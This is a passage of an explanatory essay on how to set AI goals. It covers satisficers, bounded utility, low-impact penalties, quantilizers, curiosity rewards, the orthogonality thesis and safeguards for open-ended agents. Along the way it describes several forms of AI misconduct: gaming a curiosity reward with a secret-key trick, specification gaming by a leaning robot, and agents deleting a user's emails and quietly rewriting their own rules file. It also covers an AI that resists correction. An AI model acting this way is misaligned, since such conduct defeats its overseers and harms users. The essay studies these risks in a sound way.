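| Seize every steelworks in the country | 99.999% | Yes |

The threshold rules out inaction but not extreme plans. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a satisficer takes the first action that passes its threshold. Its choice therefore depends on the order in which it considers plans. An AI that starts with ordinary plans may be fairly safe on an easy task. On a hard task, such as curing a disease, every ordinary plan may fall below the threshold, so the first plan that passes could be extreme.

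A satisficer might also build a maximizer, an agent that always looks for the highest expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out that building one can be a very effective way for the satisficer to reach its threshold.

Designers could add an upper limit to a goal. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that try to keep their expected results within a range. Before each action, they shift or narrow the range to fit what that action can achieve. They avoid maximising in more situations than a satisficer does.

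If the acceptable chance of success were 95% to 99%, the AI would reject the steelworks plan because it is too likely to succeed. But it could still seize the steelworks, make the paperclips, and then destroy the paperclips 3% of the time. That plan would be acceptable because the range limits only the chance of success, not the method.

### A wine that improves forever

Good wine usually improves for a while and then goes bad. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined EverBetter Wine, "which continues to get better forever", and asked when to drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle.

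Suppose a wine's quality equals its age in days, and its owner will live forever. No day is the best day to drink it, because the wine will always be better the next day. An owner who always waits for a better day never drinks it. Satisficing makes sense here because an owner who drinks the wine on any reasonably good day does better than one who keeps waiting.

A ceiling on the wine's quality doesn't guarantee a best day to drink it either. If the quality on day n is 1 − 1/n, it keeps improving and never reaches 1. But the ceiling limits how much is lost by stopping. Someone who drinks the wine on day 100 gives up less than 0.01 of quality, however long they might have waited. Without a ceiling, there is always a later day when the wine would be twice as good.

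Risk can also be a reason to stop. If the bottle has a 1% chance of breaking each day, the expected quality of planning to drink on day n is n × 0.99^n, which is highest on days 99 and 100. But if the wine improved by 2% every day, each day's wait would raise the expected quality by about 1%, so an owner who maximised expected quality would wait until the bottle broke.

Finite physical resources would stop any real quantity from growing forever. An agent trying to increase such a quantity would eventually be unable to increase it further, but that might not happen soon, and the agent may not know when it will.

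### Tiny chances of enormous value

The St Petersburg game, a puzzle from the eighteenth century, shows what can go wrong when utility has no upper limit. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 points if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected prize is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit, so an agent that maximises expected points would give up any fixed number of points to play once. Yet half the time it would win only 2 points, and on average it would win more than 1,000 in only one game out of 512. It would also give up whatever it won to play again.

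*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on infinite sums. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.998, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

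Each trade seems reasonable, but together they are disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

- Recklessness: it recommends giving up any certain benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one.
- Timidity: it sometimes allows people to refuse any increase in a benefit, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
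- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the benefit can make up for each slight drop in probability. A series of such trades can lead from a certain benefit to a larger one with any probability, however tiny, with each ticket better than the one before. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

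An agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when there is no upper limit on how much an outcome can be worth to it. It prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize to a certain benefit if the prize is worth more than a trillion times as much. With no upper limit, some possible prize is always worth that much.

### The case for a limit on utility, and its cost

If value has an upper limit, the dying person has a reason to stop trading. For example, if x years of life are worth x/(x + 100), their value is always less than 1.

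| Trades accepted | Years on the ticket | Probability | Expected years | Expected value with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 9,960 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | 99,501 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.994 | 994,015 | 0.9939 |

With the limit, the person accepts five trades and refuses the sixth, even though the expected number of years keeps rising. The limit also makes the St Petersburg game harmless, because the game's expected value is only 11 points if no prize can be worth more than 1,024.

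The drawback is that this person is too timid. At the sixth trade, they would refuse any number of years, even 10^50,000, to avoid a 0.1% drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas think a limit is implausible for many things people value. They especially doubt that there is a limit on how bad things can get, since further years of misery don't seem to matter less than earlier ones.

They also point out that a timid theory can make a decision depend on distant events that the decision can't affect. Suppose x good lives are worth x/(x + 100), and a rescuer can either save 100 people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving 250. If nobody else exists, saving 100 is better (0.5 against about 0.36). But if 10,000 people live happily on an unreachable planet, the gamble is better. Those lives already bring the total value close to its limit, where the curve is nearly straight, so risk reduces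 the gamble's value less.

A limit on utility doesn't make an agent stop working, either. The paperclip AI keeps recounting even though its utility can't exceed 1.

### Goals that no agent can reach

A player with only a king can't checkmate an opponent, however intelligent the player is, because the rules of chess don't allow it. Some other losing positions can still be won. The chess engine Leela, for example, has won games that it started without its queen. An AI that understood its opponent better might win from a position that a weaker player would be right to resign.

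Greater capability has often made impossible goals possible. Nobody could have walked on the Moon in 1900, however much they spent, but people did in 1969. Some goals, though, will always be impossible. No program can compute every Busy Beaver value. No agent with a finite memory can store every truth, and Fitch showed that if any truth is never known, some truth can't be known.

An agent may be unable to tell whether its goal is impossible or merely difficult. By Bostrom's reasoning, an AI told to build a perpetual-motion machine wouldn't be certain that the laws of physics rule one out. If effort didn't reduce its utility, it would keep trying. Suppose instead that success adds 1 to its utility and each attempt subtracts 0.001. The AI would then give up once the chance of success on the next attempt fell below one in a thousand. But if its utility had no upper limit, a large enough reward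 could justify attempts with far smaller chances.

### Limits on impact

Some researchers want AI to complete its task while leaving the rest of the world much as it was. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) expresses this as

U = u − μR

- u is the utility from the task itself.
- R measures how much the AI changes the world.
- μ (mu) sets how much R counts against the task.
- U is what the AI maximises.

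The task's utility has an upper limit, and the AI should be able to get close to it without much difficulty. Because the penalty has no limit, a large enough impact always outweighs success. In the table, u is the chance of making the million paperclips, μ is 0.001, and the values of R are invented.

| Plan | u | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the factory and count once | 0.99 | 10 | 0.98 |
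| Seize every steelworks in the country | 0.99999 | 10,000 | about −9 |

The AI runs the factory. If u had no limit and grew with every extra paperclip, seizing the steelworks could score highest. If μ were 0.1, the factory plan would score −0.01 and the AI would do nothing.

Defining R is the hard part. If an AI cures a cancer, millions of people live longer, which is an enormous change to the world but also the purpose of the task. Penalizing that change would discourage the AI from finding a cure, while exempting everything that follows from a cure would excuse harmful side effects too. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, finds many problems in implementing low impact and even in defining it.

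In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner proposes attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals. Seizing the steelworks would make the AI much more able to build bridges, ships or weapons, so the penalty would be high. Running one factory would hardly change those abilities. Turner tested the method in small grid worlds and in environments based on the Game of Life, which are far simpler than a national steel industry.

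A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests just telling the AI to make ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world", and argues that an AI that can't understand this can't understand "make 10 paperclips" either. This is a reasonable point about language, but understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee obeying it. Someone also has to decide how much disturbance is acceptable, because every action disturbs the world a little.

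### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different way to avoid extreme plans. Her quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top part of the list. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 share-trading plans, which earn 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000 points of profit. The most profitable plan also crashes the market, which does 10,000 points of damage that the utility function doesn't include.

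| Who chooses | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected damage | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 500.5 | 0.1% | 10 | 490.5 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 950.5 | 1% | 100 | 850.5 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 995.5 | 10% | 1,000 | −4.5 |
| Maximizer | 1,000 | 100% | 10,000 | −9,000 |

The 0.1-quantilizer earns almost as much profit as the maximizer and is far less likely to crash the market. In this example, optimising harder adds less and less profit but keeps raising the risk of a crash.

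Taylor proved that this protection is general. A quantilizer that picks from a fraction q of the list takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the base, or ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

A quantilizer could also finish the paperclip task. If the base distribution describes how people count paperclips, some of its plans may include three or four recounts, but almost none will include a giant computer. For the same reason, a quantilizer would rarely hand the job to a maximizer.

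The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If a crash did a million points of damage, a person choosing at random would cause an expected 1,000 points, and the 0.1-quantilizer would cause an expected 10,000. A base that includes plans no sensible person would consider offers little protection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends its results to quantilizers that start with all outcomes equally likely.

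A quantilizer can also fail when it makes repeated choices. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual actions in a row, and a person has a 10% chance of taking each one. The chance that the person takes all ten is one in ten billion. But if each of these actions has the highest expected utility at its step, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately at every step is certain to take all ten.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that the guarantee also requires an upper limit on any benefits that the utility function leaves out. Suppose the top 100 of the 1,000 plans each have a hidden cost of 9 points and the other 900 each have a hidden benefit of 1. A person choosing at random has an average hidden cost of zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer always loses 9 points. If the hidden costs and benefits were a thousand times larger, the quantilizer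 would lose 9,000 points, while the person's average would still be zero.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, using a proxy reward in each. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. A program trained to maximize this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers that learned from human play did better than the maximizers in all three games.

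Compared with programs that imitated people, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game of the three in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from only a sample of people's games, so they could only approximate Taylor's method.

Theory also supports limiting AI more generally. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, in its mathematical model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. But if the proxy contains a modest amount, an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can still improve on present conditions. The limited agent pursues the proxy but is penalized for moving away from policies that look best without the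 proxy.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* nevertheless says that satisficers and quantilizers are unlikely to be worthwhile, because they make an agent worse at everything it does. That loss was small in the trading example, where many plans were nearly as profitable as the best. But suppose only one of 1,000 possible drugs cures a disease, and an AI can tell which one. A maximizer would choose it every time, while a 0.1-quantilizer would have only a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it.

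## Knowledge or open-ended growth as an AI's goal

Designers who fix an AI's goal in advance may leave something out, and the AI may never be sure it has finished. Some writers therefore want AI to develop its own goals as it grows. Others would keep the goal fixed but make it the pursuit of knowledge, which may have no end.

### Intelligence before goals

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence starts with an agent that already has goals. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object that this leaves out the most general kind of intelligence, the process that forms agents and their goals. They call this process open-ended intelligence, and evolution is one of their main examples. It is easy to say in retrospect what problem eyes or wings solve, but it would have been very hard to foresee while they were evolving.

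Weinbaum and Veitas also reject the idea of a universal goal that includes every other goal. Pursuing some of these goals would work against others, just as heating a room works against cooling it. An agent needs a particular point of view before it can act intelligently, and they think forming one takes intelligence too.

On their account, values form in the same way. When several traders start selling the same goods, each may agree on a different price with each buyer. As buyers and sellers learn what others are paying, the prices move closer together. Nobody chooses the final price in advance, but once it is stable, it guides what everyone does.

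To make this kind of growth an AI's goal, someone would have to specify what counts as growth. Weinbaum and Veitas suggest combining two quantities, integration and operational complexity. Integration is the number of bits the parts would hold if they were independent, minus the number the whole system holds. To calculate operational complexity, one divides the system into two groups in every possible way, works out how many bits each group reveals about the other, averages the results for each size of group, and adds up the averages. The table applies their formulas to four switches, each on half the time.

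| Behaviour of the switches | Integration (bits) | Operational complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All four independent | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent pairs, each pair always matching | 2 | 2.3 |
| All four always matching | 3 | 2 |

Weinbaum and Veitas write that independent parts have the highest operational complexity, but their formula gives the independent switches a value of zero. They don't say how to combine the two quantities, and they admit that better measures are needed. They add that open-ended intelligence would be hard to use for any particular purpose, because nobody can predict what it will produce.

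### Goertzel's two aims

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel used these ideas to propose aims for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with intellectual abilities at least as broad as a person's. His *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond* proposes that a system's basic aim should be to maintain itself as an individual while transcending itself, which means growing into something its present self couldn't understand. The system should also aim to help all other systems do the same.

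Maintaining oneself and transcending oneself can conflict, since a system that changes completely may no longer be the same individual. Goertzel accepts the contradiction and suggests using paraconsistent logic, in which a statement can be both true and false. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every other statement, but in paraconsistent logic it doesn't. He would say it is both true and false that an adult is the same as the child they once were.

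Goertzel also criticises agents that only maximise expected reward. If a move abroad has an even chance of being worth 10 points or −10, its average value is zero, the same as staying at home, so such an agent would be indifferent. He would have the agent keep both possibilities in mind and perhaps change the options, for example by considering a one-month visit, or change what it counts as a reward.

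Goertzel argues that no open-ended intelligence would try to turn the universe into paperclips, because it would destroy itself in the process. He doesn't rule out a paperclip maximiser, but says it would be better to think of one as a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb, than as a form of general intelligence.

This changes what people would call the machine without making it less dangerous. A paperclip maximiser would also have a reason to preserve and improve itself as long as that helped it make more paperclips. It might need to destroy itself only after it had used up everything else.

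An AI that aimed to help all systems would have to choose between a tumour and the patient, because a tumour also maintains itself and grows. Weinbaum and Veitas note that a cancer cell can be as stable as a healthy one, and Goertzel gives no rule for making this choice. He also thinks it is generally infeasible to predict which goals a system will appear to pursue after it has transcended itself. People who gave an AI his aims would therefore have little idea what it might later do.

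### Deutsch on AGI as a person

Deutsch also thinks that a true AGI would choose its own goals, but he argues from his claim that people are universal explainers. In his view, an AGI would be one too, and therefore a person. Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* lists the main points of a talk Deutsch gave on the subject. He said that AI and AGI are opposites as computer programs, and that "trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery."

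A chess program would be worse if it considered whether chess was worth playing, but a person who couldn't consider that question would lack something important. Deutsch thinks that the ability to create new explanations includes the ability to criticise any idea, and that goals are ideas. On this view, designers who made a machine's goal impossible to question would also prevent the machine from being an AGI.

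Deutsch has argued that the safest way to deal with AGIs is to welcome them into an open society, where people correct bad ideas through criticism. He doesn't expect AGIs to outpace people, because people could use the same faster hardware.

If he is right, it would be wrong to give an AGI a permanent goal, and people would have to persuade it instead. But being a person doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since human tyrants could question their goals too. Children also inherit feelings, such as sympathy, that make them easier to raise, and a machine might have none of these. People would also need to get the faster hardware before the AGIs had gained too large a lead.

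### An AI that tries to understand the universe

Elon Musk has proposed giving AI the goal of understanding the universe. When he launched xAI in July 2023, its stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). Two days later, he said he planned to build a "good AGI" whose main purpose would be to make sense of the universe (Fortune, 2023).

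Elon Musk presented xAI's approach as a way to make AI safe. Hawley's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries* describes the approach as building an AI that is "maximally curious" and seeks the truth. Musk argued that such an AI would probably not wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe.

In a later speech, transcribed in PolitiQuote's *The goal with XAI is to have a maximally truth seeking AI*, he described truth-seeking as a means and understanding the universe as the goal. This makes sense, since an agent that deceives itself won't understand much. But an agent can seek the truth for itself and still lie to others, as a detective might when tricking a suspect to find out what happened.

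SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *The 12-year quest behind the SpaceX-xAI merger*). That August, according to Antena 3's *Elon Musk spune că „umanitatea nu va mai putea controla inteligența artificială*, Musk told employees of the software company Cursor that people would eventually be unable to control AI. He said SpaceXAI therefore needed to build technology to control it automatically before its rivals did. That technology would matter much less if curiosity alone were enough to make AI safe.

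Musk's more recent remarks also mention two aims. In an interview with Chris Anderson, he said he wanted to ensure "a good future for humanity" and to be on a path to understanding the universe, according to The News International's *Elon Musk shares his thoughts on understanding the universe*. He was talking about his own motives, but an AI built only to understand the universe would have only the second.

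### A formula for curiosity

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also proposed the Gödel machine, has worked since the early 1990s on turning curiosity into a formula. In his best-known version, an agent keeps a record of everything it has observed and tries to store it in as few bits as possible. To do this it has to find patterns, because a pattern lets it replace a long list with a short rule. Its reward is the number of bits it saves when it finds a better way to store the record:

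reward = L_old(h) − L_new(h)

- h is everything the agent has observed so far.
- L_old(h) is the number of bits it needed to store h before it learned something.
- L_new(h) is the number it needs afterwards.

Suppose an agent watches a light and records 1,000 times whether it is on (1) or off (0). Suppose also that the rule "on and off in turn" takes 30 bits to write down.

| What the agent watches | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
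|---|---|---|---|
| A light that goes on and off in turn | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |
| A light that breaks this pattern at random 10% of the time | 1,000 | about 500 | about 500 |
| A light that is on or off at random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The first light, once the agent knows the rule | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The agent soon stops earning reward from the regular light, and it earns none from random noise. It therefore doesn't get stuck watching a noisy television, as an agent that looks only for surprise would. It can never save more bits than the record contains, so it has to keep looking for new things with patterns it hasn't found. If there is no end to such patterns, the agent can keep earning reward forever.

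Yudkowsky objected that an agent could earn this reward without learning anything that matters. It could build a machine that picks a secret 128-bit key and uses it to print a million bits that look random. When the machine later reveals the key, the agent can replace the million bits with the key and a short program, saving almost a million bits. It can then repeat the process with a new key.

Another formula makes this trick less rewarding. In 2013 Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter described a version of AIXI that tries to gain as much information as possible about which environment it is in. By that standard, the secret key is worth at most 128 bits, however much the machine prints. But 128 bits about a pointless key still count as much as 128 bits about the cause of a disease. Someone would have to add a measure of importance, which would bring the usual difficulties of specifying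 a goal.

### Whether endless knowledge rules out fixed goals

An agent doesn't need to change its goals to keep learning forever. Schmidhuber's agent, for example, could do so with a formula that never changes. An agent could also drop one goal after another without learning anything.

New knowledge can make a goal unclear, as it did for the imaginary diamond maker. But a doctor who wants to cure a disease still wants to cure it after she discovers that it is really two diseases.

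Weinbaum and Veitas reach their conclusion differently. They define the most general kind of intelligence as the process that forms goals, so an agent with a fixed goal can't have it. This follows from their definition whether or not knowledge has a limit.

Deutsch makes a more substantive claim, that an agent unable to criticise its goals would also be unable to create some kinds of knowledge. This is partly testable. AlphaEvolve found new mathematical results with a scoring program it couldn't change, so an AI with a fixed goal can make some discoveries. But people chose its problems, and Deutsch could reply that choosing a good problem is the creative part. An AI that found important new problems for decades while pursuing an unchanging goal would be much stronger evidence against his claim.

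His argument also needs a standard for criticising goals. A paperclip maximiser that judges its goal by how many paperclips it will lead to will keep that goal. To reject it, the maximiser must already care about something else or discover a reason that would motivate any rational mind.

### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Money is usually not a final goal, since most people want it for what it can buy. On Bostrom's view, a highly intelligent agent won't necessarily have good goals.

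Bostrom uses intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. AIXI illustrates why he thinks this skill can serve almost any end. Its designers could reward it for paperclips instead of discoveries, and it would plan in the same way. But a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an agent that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

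In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) consider the philosophical support relatively strong for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Many people nevertheless find it absurd that a superintelligent machine could care only about paperclips. The thesis only covers which minds are possible, and training might still make some combinations of intelligence and goals far more likely than others.

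Goertzel replies that the thesis treats a system and its goals as separate, whereas in a real mind they develop together. That may be true of people, whose interests change as they learn. But just one kind of machine with a stable goal would confirm Bostrom's claim, and Goertzel doesn't rule such machines out.

Goertzel also makes two predictions that don't depend on definitions. He expects open-ended systems to have an advantage in a fast-changing world, and he suggests that a general tendency towards such systems could protect the universe against paperclip maximisers, like an immune system. He gives no evidence for the second prediction. The first is plausible if rigid systems fail to adapt, but a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal fixed and still adapt its methods as much as any other agent.

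Deutsch's side has a better reply if moral questions have true answers. Deutsch thinks they do, and that people find better answers through conjecture and criticism, as they do in science. Ecoffet and colleagues note that AIs might be more likely to reach the same moral judgments as people if moral realism is correct, meaning that some moral claims are objectively true. But an AI could know that an action was wrong and do it anyway, as some people do, so the reply works only if moral knowledge also changes what an agent wants.

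Humans provide some evidence for both sides. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet they use birth control and devote their lives to music or justice. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth comes from this ability to go beyond what evolution selected for. This shows that a process with a crude standard can produce minds that care about much better things, but also that training an AI to pursue one thing may produce an AI that wants another, which is one of the main fears in AI safety.

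### Whether a knowledge-seeking AI would spare people

Musk is right that people are interesting. Eight billion of them speak thousands of languages and keep inventing things that nobody predicted. If people are universal explainers, they could go on inventing indefinitely, and an AI that destroyed them would lose a source of knowledge it might never get back. A cautious AI that sought knowledge would therefore have some reason not to destroy them.

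But experiments use resources that people need. According to Fanpage.it's *Catapulte sulla Luna e resti di antiche civiltà aliene*, Musk told xAI's staff in February 2026 that a really powerful AI would require a factory on the Moon to make computing satellites. He wanted to use a growing share of the Sun's energy. An AI that wanted larger telescopes and particle accelerators might also want the energy and land that people live on.

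Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources. If it uses x units to keep people alive and study them, it gains √x units of knowledge. If it uses y units for physics, it gains 10√y.

| Units for people | Units for physics | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 99 | 100.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 93.9 |

Returns diminish in both fields, so the AI does best by dividing its resources, but it gives people only about one unit. If all of humanity needed 20 units to survive, the AI would keep about one person in twenty. In this example, curiosity is a reason to keep a sample of humanity but not everybody. Keeping everyone would reduce the AI's knowledge by less than 7%, so even a modest concern for people's lives could change its decision, though that concern would have to come from something other than curiosity.

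Curiosity wouldn't ensure that the survivors were well treated either. Researchers could learn a lot by separating twins at birth or infecting healthy people with diseases, but they care about the people involved, so they don't. Many humans find chimpanzees fascinating, but this hasn't kept chimpanzees out of laboratories or saved their forests. An AI might also decide that a detailed recording of a person was as informative as the person.

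### Whether knowledge is good in itself

Even an AI that never harmed anyone might produce knowledge of no value. After the last conscious being had died, an automated laboratory could continue to discover theorems and store them in an archive that nobody would ever read. Recorded knowledge would grow every day. If knowledge is good in itself, this universe should be getting better, but many people would say that it isn't.

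The philosopher W. D. Ross included knowledge among the things that are good in themselves, along with virtue and pleasure. But he thought of knowledge as a state of someone's mind, so the archive wouldn't count unless the laboratory had a mind. Bostrom has described a similar future, full of technological wonders but with nobody conscious to enjoy them, as a Disneyland without children.

Even if the archive has some value, making knowledge an AI's only goal would be hard to defend, because people value many other things. Ecoffet and colleagues mention love, justice, virtue and spiritual experience alongside creativity and intellectual engagement. An AI that maximised knowledge alone would leave out most of these, as the care home's program left out company for the residents.

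Much knowledge also seems to matter only because of what it does for someone. Most people have no use for the exact number of grains of sand on a beach, while a cure for malaria would save hundreds of thousands of lives a year. Some knowledge, such as an easy recipe for a deadly virus, could make the world much worse. An AI would need to tell helpful discoveries from dangerous ones, which again requires knowing what people value.

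### How open-ended systems could go wrong

Open-ended systems can also produce agents with goals their designers did not intend. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer wants (the ideal objective), what the search rewards (the explicit incentives), and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives), each of which can differ from the others. If we imagine that evolution's purpose was to produce beneficial intelligence, its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, and the agent incentives were drives such as hunger. Hunger once kept people alive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

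In an ordinary training run, the designer usually rewards something close to what they want. In an open-ended search, the designer instead sets up conditions that they hope will lead to it, much as a regulator tries to steer an economy. The results of such indirect control vary a lot. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees".

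*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adds that safety test results can become outdated. Suppose a system designs new chemicals, and its first hundred designs all fall below an agreed level of risk. Because the system is meant to produce increasingly unpredictable designs, those hundred may be a poor guide to the thousandth. Early evidence that the system is aligned with human values can become unreliable in the same way. Harmful results are also hard to trace to their causes, because small early differences can lead a search in completely different directions.

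The risk from an unpredictable system depends on what it can do with its discoveries. A program that invents surprising chess moves, for example, harms nobody. Sheth and colleagues therefore give most attention to agents that use language models and can act outside a test environment.

Their examples involve OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on people's own computers. One agent began deleting a user's emails after it shortened its record of the conversation to save space and lost an instruction to ask first. The user couldn't stop it remotely. Another agent scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to the file that guides its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. These agents weren't fully open-ended, but the second case shows how a system can drift when it can change its own rules.

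Sheth and colleagues also claim that a system can't maximize speed, novelty and safety at once, and that improving any two must make the third worse. They don't prove this, and it can't be true of every system, since a badly designed one might become faster, more creative and safer after one repair. The claim is more plausible for systems that already make the best use of their methods. For example, a laboratory that already works this way would have to produce fewer results in order to check each one properly.

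### Proposed safeguards

Ecoffet and colleagues say they can offer few confident recommendations, so they mostly propose experiments. One is to run a search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies soon produce very different things, the search will be hard to control. Another is to have a search find as many new ways of moving a robot as possible without ever trying one that crashes it into a wall. This is harder than discarding dangerous results afterwards, because the search has to predict which movements are dangerous before trying them.

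Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a search close to behaviour that people know is safe. They also propose limiting how much more complicated each new result can be than the last, so that people have time to understand it. Such limits would probably help, but they restrict what the system can discover. If the safe region stays the same, the search may eventually run out of new things to find there, but if the region grows around each new result, many small steps can take the search far from where it began.

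People also need to understand what the system produces. Ecoffet and colleagues want automatic methods for explaining new kinds of AI, because a search might invent designs as hard to understand as the brain, which scientists still can't fully explain. Hughes and colleagues would go further and build systems whose purpose includes teaching people. They also want such a system to point out, without being asked, unexpected results that could be important.

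If a system produced thousands of results a day, nobody could check them all by hand. Sheth and colleagues propose simple monitors that check every result and pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors or to people. They also suggest overseers that evolve along with the system. This might keep the overseers from falling behind, but they could drift too, and somebody would have to check them.

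The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. Hughes and colleagues think researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on the design. They expect some dangers will be impossible to predict, and they want systems and society to become safer by responding to each problem as it appears. Sheth and colleagues want researchers to deal with the risks before anyone deploys such systems widely, with audits for the most capable ones and tighter limits where mistakes could be irreversible.

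Responding to problems as they appear fits Deutsch's view that people make progress by correcting errors. This works well for a faulty theorem, which mathematicians can withdraw, and fairly well for deleted emails if the user has a copy. It would work much worse for an engineered virus that had already spread, or for an AI that could stop people from correcting it.
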